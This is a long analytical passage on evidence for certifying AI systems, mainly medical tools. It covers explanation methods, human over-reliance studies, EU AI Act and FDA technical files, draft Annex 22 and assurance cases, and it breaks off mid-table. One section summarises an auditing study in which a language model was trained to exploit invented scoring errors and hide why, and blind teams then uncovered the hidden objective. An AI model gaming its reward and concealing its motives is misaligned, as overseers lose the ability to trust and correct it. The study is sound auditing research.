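The evidence closest to certification consists of experts' opinions. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts by video between January and March 2024. They looked for people who knew about both AI certification and explanation methods, mostly through their own professional networks, and excluded two further interviews because the interviewees lacked this expertise. All 15 experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The interviewers asked them how they used explanation methods, whether certification should include these methods and what they expected in future. Two coders identified themes in the transcripts and settled ambiguous passages together.

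One group of experts expected explanation methods to matter little, either because performance thresholds and other rules are already sufficient or because the methods can't be robust and complete enough for complex systems. The other group, which included many who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so it should include a method that finds them even if the method's quality can't be quantified. This second group still saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, and considered human inspectors essential.

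Fresz and colleagues also summarised how much impact each expert expected explanation methods to have on certification. Three expected a low impact, three low to medium, eight medium and one medium to high. All five who were actively researching explanation methods expected at least a medium impact, compared with four of the other ten. Those five may know better what the methods can do, or they may overrate their own field, and 15 interviews are too few to tell which.

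Almost all the experts agreed that explainability cannot be truly measured, or at least not without user studies. One pointed out that user studies are difficult too, because people differ so much in what they understand. This makes it hard to apply the AI Act's requirement for an appropriate degree of transparency. Interviewees also called for clear certification requirements, such as specific metrics, which partly conflicts with the doubt most of them had that explainability can be measured.

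Two of the most experienced certification experts warned that certification has so far examined whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to a standard, and has no process for checking whether that evidence is correct. This works fairly well when the evidence is a record of a test, because an honest manufacturer knows whether it ran the test. But an honest manufacturer can unknowingly submit a wrong explanation, because explanation methods are unreliable. Fresz and colleagues ask who should then be responsible, since manufacturers can hardly guarantee that their explanations are correct, and assessors would need considerable expertise to examine how the explanations were produced.

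The warning is too broad when applied to notified bodies under the AI Act, because they will be able to demand further tests and run their own. But it applies well to explanations, because an assessor who only checks that the file contains a SHAP chart will accept any chart, whatever it shows.

### What users say they want

The MHRA asked a wider group about explanations at an online workshop on 18 March 2025, during the AI Airlock's pilot phase. Participants came from the agency, the health service, industry and universities. They agreed that different people need different explanations:

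| Group | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Developers | How the tool works and how to fix it when something goes wrong |
| Regulators | Whether it is safe and effective, with enough detail to check |
| Clinicians | Whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice |
| Patients | How a decision about their health came about, in plain language |

Participants thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and local ones more useful to clinicians. They warned that too little detail can lead to blind trust, while too much can overwhelm people and reduce their confidence. Some argued that a little knowledge of AI can make users overconfident, so designers should assume minimal expertise. Participants preferred a short summary that lets users open more detail when they need it.

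Participants were less sure about SHAP and LIME, because their calculations need explaining too and they may pick out factors that don't match clinical reasoning. Participants suggested comparing several methods and checking whether the results seem plausible to clinicians. But an assessor who relies on plausibility could accept a faulty tool because its explanation sounds right, or reject a sound one because it has found a real pattern that clinicians don't know about. Participants also suggested testing explanation tools carefully with the people who will use them, which would produce better evidence.

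The workshop's main example was OncoFlow, a tool that prepares breast cancer cases for meetings where specialists agree on treatment. One part extracts facts from medical reports, and another matches those facts to treatment guidelines. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how the developers set out to compare hand-written text rules, language models and a hybrid of the two, using 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from a London hospital trust. They expected simpler methods to be easier to explain and language models to perform better.

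The rules performed poorly on both tasks. The best language model setup extracted clinical facts with up to 90% accuracy. For matching, the developers combined a language model with a search of the guidelines. This system found the relevant passages in national and European guidelines with 92% accuracy and matched drug protocols with 100% accuracy. The case study is meant to be about the trade-off between explainability and performance, but it gives no comparable explainability score for each model, so it doesn't show how much explainability the developers gave up for the better performance of language models.

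The developers used SHAP and LIME to show which parts of a report influenced the output. For extraction, SHAP ranked cancer spread to distant organs and HER2 status (whether the tumour makes large amounts of the HER2 protein) highest. For matching, LIME weighted lymph nodes and tumour size most heavily. Clinicians reviewed the outputs to judge whether they were meaningful and trustworthy. The results are reassuring because a cancer specialist would expect all these features to matter, but an explanation that misrepresented how the system reached its output could have listed the same ones.

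OncoFlow also surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve (75%) called understanding the AI's reasoning "extremely important", and 15 wanted to know how the model weighted clinical features. All preferred a mixture of text and graphics. Only three were satisfied with a brief summary, and only one would accept a recommendation with no reasoning.

These answers describe what clinicians prefer, but they don't show whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong recommendations, because the survey did not ask them to find any. The tool had a hallucination rate of 3.4%, so the developers could have tested this by mixing hallucinated outputs with correct ones, showing half the clinicians the explanations, and counting how many errors each half found.

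Senior radiologists surveyed in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) named bias in the training data as a primary concern, but the paper leaves the question of whether explanations can reveal such bias to future work. People's survey answers may also differ from their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research which found that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it.

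### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separately measured how well people understood a model, how closely they agreed with it and how well they corrected its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and some participants were shown how it worked. Everyone who had this help saw the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

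People who could see the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who saw only the prediction.

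The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the strange floor plan. When they added a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a review of over-reliance, also reports that forming a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can reduce it.

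An assessor can use both remedies by asking for a list of the most unusual test cases and writing down the expected answers before opening the manufacturer's explanations. The experiments are weaker evidence against interpretable models in certification, because the participants had a few minutes and a screen full of numbers, whereas an assessor with a scoring table can work through every combination.

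Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to an assessor's task, because their 200 participants judged whole models. About half had trained a machine-learning model themselves. The models identified dog breeds, and the researchers had made some of them rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag on the picture. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group that such signals might be present. The median ratings were:

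| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Human concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that received concept-based explanations clearly rejected the faulty models, and only when it had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods are ineffective when the user doesn't already know what to look for.

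The ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations. Without explanations, unwarned participants rated sound and faulty models the same, while heatmaps and concepts each lowered the faulty model's rating to 3. A rating of 3 means undecided, and an undecided assessor can still ask for more tests. The training images only made people more doubtful about both kinds of model.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the methods on X-rays of hands, using a model that relied on a hospital's tag. Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was on the image, but they also did so for models that ignored the tag. They did poorly with a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. To confirm a suspicion with a heatmap, an assessor therefore has to supply images that contain the suspected signal, then remove the signal and check whether the model's output changes.

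### Agreeing more often

An explanation that merely persuades people to follow a system's advice will improve their results if the system is usually right. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

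Suppose a tool with these effects gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are correct. With explanations, users accept about 42 more of the correct ones and override about two fewer of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rises by about four percentage points, although they are no better at catching errors. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect. The higher accuracy might satisfy a hospital, but it should not satisfy an assessor whose safety argument relies on users to catch errors.

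Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure and gave some of them advice from a deliberately and systematically biased AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

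*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* reports a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone, and the article attributes this to the radiologists being better able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes another study in which explanations helped clinicians both to accept correct advice and to reject incorrect advice.

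Senoner's study is good evidence that heatmaps can help a radiologist reading individual images. Jabbour's study is closer to an assessor's concern because the fault was systematic. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* also accepts that explanations may not reliably detect when a model relies on irrelevant patterns.

Some of the benefit may not come from the explanation's content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME highlighting improved their decisions, but so did highlighting random words. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. A manufacturer that claims its heatmaps improve expert judgement should therefore compare them with random heatmaps as well as with none.

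Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants whose explanations pointed to specific passages of evidence followed wrong advice no more often than those without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that participants found the explanations more helpful than none, but their reliance on the AI did not change. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians did the same task in three rounds, with explanations added in the last. Their confidence rose over the rounds, but their reliance and stated trust did not change significantly. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice.

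#### Does expertise protect people?

Expertise gives an assessor some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%. The comparison tested the effect of the AI's suggestions, not of explanations.

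*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin disease in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted its mistakes better. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites other research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts gained little. These findings are consistent if people with less knowledge of their own respond more strongly to explanations, good or bad.

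Experience with AI is distinct from medical expertise. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that text explanations misled people without AI experience in 73.3% of cases and people with it in 36.9%. But bar charts misled the experienced group in 59.0% of cases. These figures are descriptive and were not tested statistically. They still give assessors a reason for caution, because many assessors have AI experience and SHAP results are often shown as bar charts.

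### When explanations revealed a fault

Several of the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed had used explanation methods to find real problems in AI systems, including errors in an image system and bias in a text system. The methods also often failed. Some explanations were too complex for their users, and the methods one interviewee tested couldn't detect frequency patterns in time-series data. In most of these cases, developers were looking for faults in their own models, which is easier than judging someone else's.

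In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed a model that recommended loans to 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model used five facts about each applicant, including sex, and favoured men. Different groups saw its decisions explained by different tools, including SHAP and LIME. Displays that stated each fact's contribution directly helped people understand the model. People who understood it better were more likely to see the bias, and those who saw the bias trusted the model less.

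When Kaufman and colleagues changed the design of the displays so that people perceived less bias, trust rose even though the model was just as biased. How well people thought they understood the model was only weakly related to how well they actually understood it, with a correlation of 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a cruder model. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which qualifies lawyers in the United States, and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants saw one of three displays:

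- the candidate's profile, the decision and the name of the university behind the model
- the same, plus accuracy figures
- all of that, plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates

Everything on the screen was true, but the display left out relevant facts. For example, it gave the model's accuracy as 93.7% without mentioning that predicting a pass for everyone would have scored 94.8%. Participants with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They were also more satisfied with the explanation and trusted the model more than people with the shortest display did. The group with the shortest display noticed possible unfairness most often, at 12 of 28 people. No participant worked out exactly what the model was doing.

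In the loan experiment, the display showed what the model used, and sex was one of only five items. The display in the bar exam experiment showed a lot of other information, including charts of a candidate's scores, but not what the model used. An assessor can test any explanation in a file by asking whether it would look different if the suspected fault were present. The charts would have looked the same for any model, so even if they were accurate, they were not evidence about this one.

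Asking people about a specific fault also helps. In a small study in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people saw explanations of a hate-speech detector's decisions and rated how much each decision seemed to depend on racial bias. With some explanation methods, their ratings corresponded well to the detector's measured unfairness. They already knew from the question what to look for, much as people in the dog breed study did from the warning.

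#### A blind audit

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise that more closely resembles an assessor's investigation. One group of researchers invented 52 errors and taught a language model that the program scoring answers during training makes them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited others left out of this training. For example, the program supposedly gave high scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it made no sense. The researchers also trained the model to conceal why it did this. Four other teams, who knew none of this, then had to find the cause of the model's behaviour.

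Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. On the fastest team, one researcher succeeded in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal signals into patterns that people can try to label. The researcher followed a suspicious pattern to the training documents about scoring errors.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning located those documents just as well. The interpretability method did better on a more specific question. When the researchers started from an omelette recipe containing chocolate, the search returned more recipes, while the model's internal patterns led to the scoring errors. Switching those patterns on and off confirmed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

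The exercise involved only one model and four teams, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions about which team did best. A small part of the training data explained the whole fault, and an auditor of a real product could not count on this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted faults help as much with natural ones. The exercise supports requiring the training data in a manufacturer's file more strongly than it supports requiring an interpretability report.

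### How closely the participants resemble assessors

No published experiment appears to have tested certifying assessors. Anthropic's teams had the most similar task, since they investigated a whole system and wrote a report, but they were AI researchers and knew the model was odd. Participants in the dog breed study also judged whole models, but with much less time and no file. Clinicians have the medical knowledge that many assessors have, but in these studies they judged one patient at a time. The online participants who rated loan and exam models have little in common with assessors except ordinary human weaknesses.

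Assessors can spend weeks on a file, consult a colleague and send questions back to the manufacturer, advantages that none of the experiments reproduce. Assessors also face pressures that the participants did not, such as a queue of other files and a client who is paying for the review.

Researchers could directly test how explanations affect assessors' judgement. They could take files for products that assessors have already approved, add one serious fault to half of them, and include the explanations in only some copies. If explanations raised the rejection rate for faulty products from 40% to 60%, the study would need nearly 100 assessors with explanations and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about four assessors from each of the EU's 51 notified bodies, or fewer if each assessor reviewed several files.

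## What the developer's technical file contains

The technical file is the set of documents in which a developer describes a system and presents the evidence for it. The assessor receives test results, training records and explanations in this file, and has to follow a claim from one document to the next to judge it.

### Following one claim

If the maker claims that the CT tool is accurate for patients over 75, six parts of the file are relevant to that claim.

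The company has to define "accurate" in the stated use. It might promise that its system will find at least 85% of lung cancers in patients over 75, with a radiologist reading every scan. Without a figure, the assessor has no pass mark, and the company can present almost any result as a success.

The data description shows which older patients the test covered. Suppose 24 of the 100 patients with cancer in the company's test were over 75. Older patients often find it harder to hold their breath, which blurs the scan. If the company removed blurred scans without recording this, the assessor can't tell that the test covered only the patients who are easiest to scan.

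According to the test report, the tool found 21 of the 24 cancers, or 87.5%. That is above the pass mark, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%. If the report gave only the overall figure of 92%, the assessor could not check the claim. The assessor also needs a test plan dated before the test, because otherwise the company could have tried several age limits and reported the one with the best result.

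The list of known limits should include what the three missed cancers had in common, perhaps that all three lay next to old scars in the lung. Without that list, the assessor can't tell whether the misses follow a pattern or happened by chance.

The instructions have to state the limit for the radiologist. Developers often count a warning as a safety measure, and an assessor needs the instructions to check that the warning exists.

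The logs show whether the claim holds in use. At a first certification, no hospital logs exist yet, so the assessor reviews the plan for what the tool will record. If the tool doesn't record age, nobody can check the claim later. Nor can anyone tell whether a missed cancer came from the version in the test report or from an update unless the tool records its software version.

### Datasheets, model cards and public statements

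Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, following the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing their properties. A datasheet explains why someone collected the data, what they contain, who labelled them and which uses they don't suit. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use and performance, with separate results for groups such as age bands.

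For the claim about patients over 75, the datasheet would give the number of older patients and the exclusions, and the model card would give the figure of 21 out of 24. The developer writes both summaries, so the assessor still needs the test records to confirm the figures.

An explainability statement describes for the public, in plain language, where a company uses AI, why, and roughly how the system reaches its results. In Britain, Healthily, which makes a symptom-checking app, published an early one in 2021. These statements rarely contain enough detail to support a claim about accuracy, but an assessor can compare them with the technical file. If the statement describes a tool that helps radiologists and the file describes one that sets scans aside unread, the company has to explain the difference.

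### What the AI Act and the FDA ask for

A developer must have the technical file for a high-risk system ready before selling it, under the AI Act's rules on technical documentation (the European Commission's *Article 11*). Annex IV of the Act sets out the minimum contents. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page begins with the intended purpose, the provider's name and the version, including how it relates to earlier versions. Later items include:

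- where the training data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the system's general logic and main design choices
- test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible
- accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the developer intends the system to be used
- changes over the system's life and a plan for monitoring it after sale

The requirement to report accuracy by group directly covers the claim about patients over 75. But Annex IV doesn't mention confidence intervals, so a company could report 87.5% without showing how uncertain that figure is.

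For a medical device, the manufacturer draws up one file that covers both the AI Act and device law. Article 11 as it stood before the July 2026 amendment, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the Commission to create a simplified form for small firms and requires notified bodies to accept it. A shorter form saves these firms work, but the assessor may need to ask more questions.

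The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies divides the material into a credibility assessment plan, which records the first four of the guidance's seven steps, and a credibility assessment report. If a company discusses the plan with FDA staff before testing, the staff can object to a weak test before anyone knows the result.

The full list for the plan is more technical than Annex IV. It includes the model's inputs and structure, the training settings, any pre-trained model the company started from, and how the company kept the test data separate. The company has to justify using any data for both development and testing. It should also describe how reliable the reference answers are and give a confidence interval with every performance figure.

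The company may submit the report or keep it for an inspection, depending on what it agrees with the FDA. If the company keeps it, the first outside assessor to read the report may be an inspector who arrives after the company has started using the model.

### Recorded explanations in drug manufacturing

Neither Annex IV nor the FDA's draft requires SHAP charts or heatmaps. But a proposed addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines would require them for some uses. The European Commission wrote the proposal with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates.

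PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use large language models for critical work. The system that inspects Drug B's vials could qualify.

Before testing, the manufacturer has to set pass marks at least as high as the performance of the process the AI replaces. To do so, it first has to measure how well its current inspectors perform, which many companies may never have done.

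The manufacturer must also record how many times it has used each set of test data. If it tries 20 versions of a model on the same 100 defective vials, and every version really finds 90% of defects, the best one will probably score about 95% by luck. An inspector who sees only the final report would believe that the model finds 95% of defects.

During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heatmaps where applicable. A reviewer then checks those features before approving the test results. If the heatmaps for 30 rejected vials highlight a reflection on the glass rather than the liquid level, the reviewer has found a fault that the accuracy figures may not show.

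The draft doesn't specify the settings for these methods or require a check that the explanations depend on the model. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the clause with plausible pictures that don't depend on the model. The clause is more useful combined with another that requires the manufacturer to keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical objects. If the manufacturer also keeps the tested version of the model, an inspector can cover the reflection in the stored images and run the model again.

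Europe's draft Annex 22 allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, the company has to monitor that person's training and consistency and keep records of the reviews. A consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why reviewing outputs one at a time may not be enough. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable to the quality team, which approved it. The fault appeared only when someone compared several months of records by site and found that one site's problems were always rated medium or low. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and it looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. Such a comparison is possible only if the log includes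 the site.

Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the new date. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency is also reconsidering its position on language models and held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. If the final version allows language models in critical work, the explanation clause will need more than SHAP and heatmaps, which suit a model that accepts or rejects a vial better than one that writes a report.

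### Proposals for joining the parts

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Danilo Brajovic and colleagues, 2023) presents a reporting scheme designed with outside auditors in mind. It revises the data card and model card to match EU requirements. It also adds a use-case card at the start, which describes the task and its risks, and an operation card at the end, which covers how the company will run and monitor the system. Datasheets and model cards mostly leave out this information. For the CT tool, the use-case card would define the claim about patients over 75, and the operation card would set out how the company plans to check that claim in hospitals.

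*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, also includes a procedure for judging the developer's material. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the developer works out how much protection the application needs, analyses the risks, sets criteria and lists the measures taken. An overall assessment follows for each risk area, and the assessor then weighs the dimensions against each other.

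The catalogue treats auditability as a separate risk area from making the system understandable to users or experts. The distinction is useful because a company can give radiologists clear explanations and still have records that nobody can trace. A disadvantage of the six dimensions is that one weakness can belong to several of them. For example, the small number of patients over 75 affects both fairness and reliability, so an assessor who finds it under one heading has to remember it under the other.

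Two standards in England's National Health Service (NHS) require developers of health software, and the organisations that install it, to keep a hazard log and a clinical safety case. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations of an AI system's outputs to these documents. The proposal assigns evidence from these explanations to each of five checkpoints, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release. For example, a SHAP summary might go into the hazard log, and explanations of individual cases into the safety case.

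Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP attributed much of the system's output to age and white blood cell count and little to lactate and breathing rate, both of which can signal sepsis. The developer recorded as a hazard that the system might miss unusual cases, added data and retrained the model. The new SHAP results were more balanced.

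This is a sensible way to use an explanation to find a possible fault, but the example doesn't give error rates for the two versions of the model. A model with more balanced SHAP values could miss just as many patients. The developer should have counted the sepsis cases with high lactate that each version missed. Gigiu does regard explanations as supporting evidence that cannot settle a question alone.

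The last checkpoint tracks whether explanations change over time. For a model that is no longer being trained, a shift in average SHAP values may mean only that the hospital is seeing different patients. The shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

| Format | Use | Data | Tests | Explanation | Change history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Suitable and unsuitable uses of the data | Main subject | None | None | Updates to the data |
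| Model card | Intended use | Short summary | Results by group | Not required | Version and date |
| Explainability statement | Where and why the company uses AI | General description | Little detail | Plain-language account | Usually little |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Intended purpose | Origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Signed reports, accuracy by group | General logic and design choices | Changes over the system's life |
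| FDA plan and report | Question and context of use | Development and test data, and any overlap | Results with confidence intervals | Description of the model, no explanation tools | Departures from the plan, software versions |
| Draft Annex 22 | Task and all expected inputs | Independent test data, which the company keeps | Pass marks set in advance | Features behind each test decision | Formal control of every change |
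| Brajovic's cards | Use-case card | Data card | Model card | Part of the model card | Operation card |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Profile of the application | Measures in each dimension | Reliability criteria | Transparency for users and experts | Control of changes over time |
| NHS proposal | Existing safety documents | Bias checks in the hazard log | Explanations alongside test results | Five checkpoints | Shifts in explanations |

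### Which records to keep

An assessor can repeat a test only if the company has kept the data. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, examine what keeping it would mean for factories that use AI to inspect Class III medical devices, the highest risk class, which includes stents and pacemakers. They assume that the AI Act would treat these systems as high-risk, and acknowledge that this is their own inference. The inference is debatable because the camera stays in the factory and is not part of the device. But the practical problems they describe would arise under any rule that requires companies to keep images.

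Manufacturers of these devices often keep validation records for as long as patients are likely to live, which can be more than 70 years. They have not had to keep the raw images used for training. Emerging AI standards imply that they should, and may also lead them to keep images from everyday inspections so that someone can review a decision later. Zanon Diaz and colleagues warn that secure storage could become too expensive for manufacturers with thousands of inspection points.

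They don't give a cost, but the volumes are easy to estimate. A station that checks 1,000 devices a day and takes ten 20-megabyte images of each produces 200 gigabytes a day, or about 50 terabytes in a working year. Over 70 years, that would come to about 3,500 terabytes.

To reduce the burden, the paper suggests keeping every image the system classed as defective and a random sample of the rest. This works well for studying false alarms. But any defects the system missed are among the images it passed, so a 1% sample would keep only about one in 100 of those defects. A manufacturer could keep all the images for the first year or two, when many faults are likely to appear, and thin them out later.

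The AI Act's own retention periods also leave a gap. Providers must keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for automatic logs is six months. If the CT tool misses a small cancer, doctors may not find it for another year or two, and by then the record of what the tool marked may no longer exist. An assessor reviewing the monitoring plan should therefore ask how long it typically takes to discover an error.

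One published standard recommends explanation tools, and Zanon Diaz and colleagues expect that companies will have to treat this recommendation as mandatory for high-risk uses. But there is little agreement on how to validate these tools for a regulated factory. Their results depend on the model and the task, interpreting those results is subjective, and there are no standard benchmarks. The researchers would use the tools to investigate faults but not to approve a product.

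Instead, it proposes careful control of the data. The manufacturer would document how it collected and labelled images, record where labellers disagreed, keep every version of the datasets and watch for changes in the incoming images. Factories already run some processes this way, controlling the inputs and checking the outputs without being able to observe what happens in between.

An inspector can check these records, a clear advantage over a heatmap. But like the records in EASA's learning assurance, they can't show what the network learned, so someone still has to examine its behaviour. The proposal also leaves manufacturers with inconsistent requirements. Under the current draft of Annex 22, a company would record explanations for a camera that inspects vials of medicine, but no equivalent rule applies to a similar camera that inspects stents.

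Real defects are also scarce. A good factory may take too long to produce the roughly 300 needed to support a claim that the miss rate is below one in 100, so manufacturers sometimes make artificial ones. The file should identify the artificial defects, because a scratch an engineer makes with a needle may be easier to see than one from a worn machine.

### How complete the records are

Most technical files are confidential, so researchers have studied the summaries that the FDA publishes after it clears or approves a device. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 characteristics, such as the source of the data and the performance results. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. After the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, the average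 rose by only 0.88 points. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), John Lin and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 691 devices and found that 95.5% contained no demographic information. A hospital could not use those summaries to check a claim about patients over 75.

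These studies measure what the public can see. FDA reviewers receive much more, and a company with an excellent file may publish a poor summary. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the quality of certification, but they show that outsiders can rarely check it.

For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU who work with machine learning or check its compliance with the law. Interviewees said that datasheets and model cards were usually written after the work was finished, had no connection to the software that processed the data, and soon went out of date. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report, and would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to reconstruct the full history of a dataset. An engineer could show what the team had tested in the past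 month, but not what had happened at every step.

Most of the interviewees worked in finance or auditing, and only one worked in health. Medical device companies have long had to run formal quality systems, so their records may be better. But the interviews suggest that an assessor shouldn't assume the developers wrote a tidy datasheet at the time they collected the data. The assessor can quickly check by comparing the datasheet's date with the dates in the software's change records.

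Keeping complete records can also conflict with privacy law. One interviewee asked how a company that receives a deletion request can remove the person's data from old training sets and derived features. If a patient's scan must be removed from the CT tool's test set, a second assessor can no longer repeat the test exactly. The company should at least record how many cases it removed and whether the result changed.

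### When a complete file hides a weak argument

Critics of longer documentation requirements often object that companies will learn to fill in every heading without making a good case. This could happen with the claim about patients over 75. The file could contain a clear pass mark, a full data description, a signed test report, a list of limits, instructions and a logging plan, and an assessor working through a checklist would tick all six. Yet finding 21 of 24 cancers can't establish that the tool finds at least 85%, because the true figure could easily be 70%.

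Such a weakness is harder to find in a long file. In 2,000 pages, the age breakdown may be in one appendix and the pass mark in another. Explanations can add to the problem, since a company can meet the requirement to describe a system's general logic with a circuit explanation even if other reasonable settings would produce a contradictory one.

The objection is a sound warning against judging files by completeness, but it doesn't justify asking for less documentation. If the company had left out the age breakdown, the assessor couldn't have discovered that the claim rested on 24 patients. Most of the formats lack an explicit link between each claim and its evidence. An assurance case is meant to supply that link.

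Even without one, an assessor can choose the few claims that matter most for safety and trace each one through the file before reading the rest. It also helps to start from a single failure, such as one of the three missed cancers, and ask the company for the original scan, the confirmed diagnosis, the tool's output, the software version and the warning that radiologists will receive. A company with good records should be able to produce all five within a day. If it needs three weeks, or the scan turns out to come from a test of a different version, the assessor has learned something about the company's records that the file's completed headings would not have shown.

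## How assessors weigh evidence, agree and record reasons

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given environment. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Standards already require such cases in fields including rail, nuclear power, defence and car-making. Unlike most documentation formats, an assurance case links claims to evidence, so an assessor can challenge the argument one step at a time.

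### A small case for the CT tool

The author of a case starts with the claim that matters most and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A very short case for the CT tool might look like this:

| Part of the case | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The tool is acceptably safe for marking possible lung cancers in adults, with a radiologist reading every scan | The four claims below |
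| Sub-claim 1 | The tool finds at least 80% of the cancers | The company's test, in which it found 92 of 100 |
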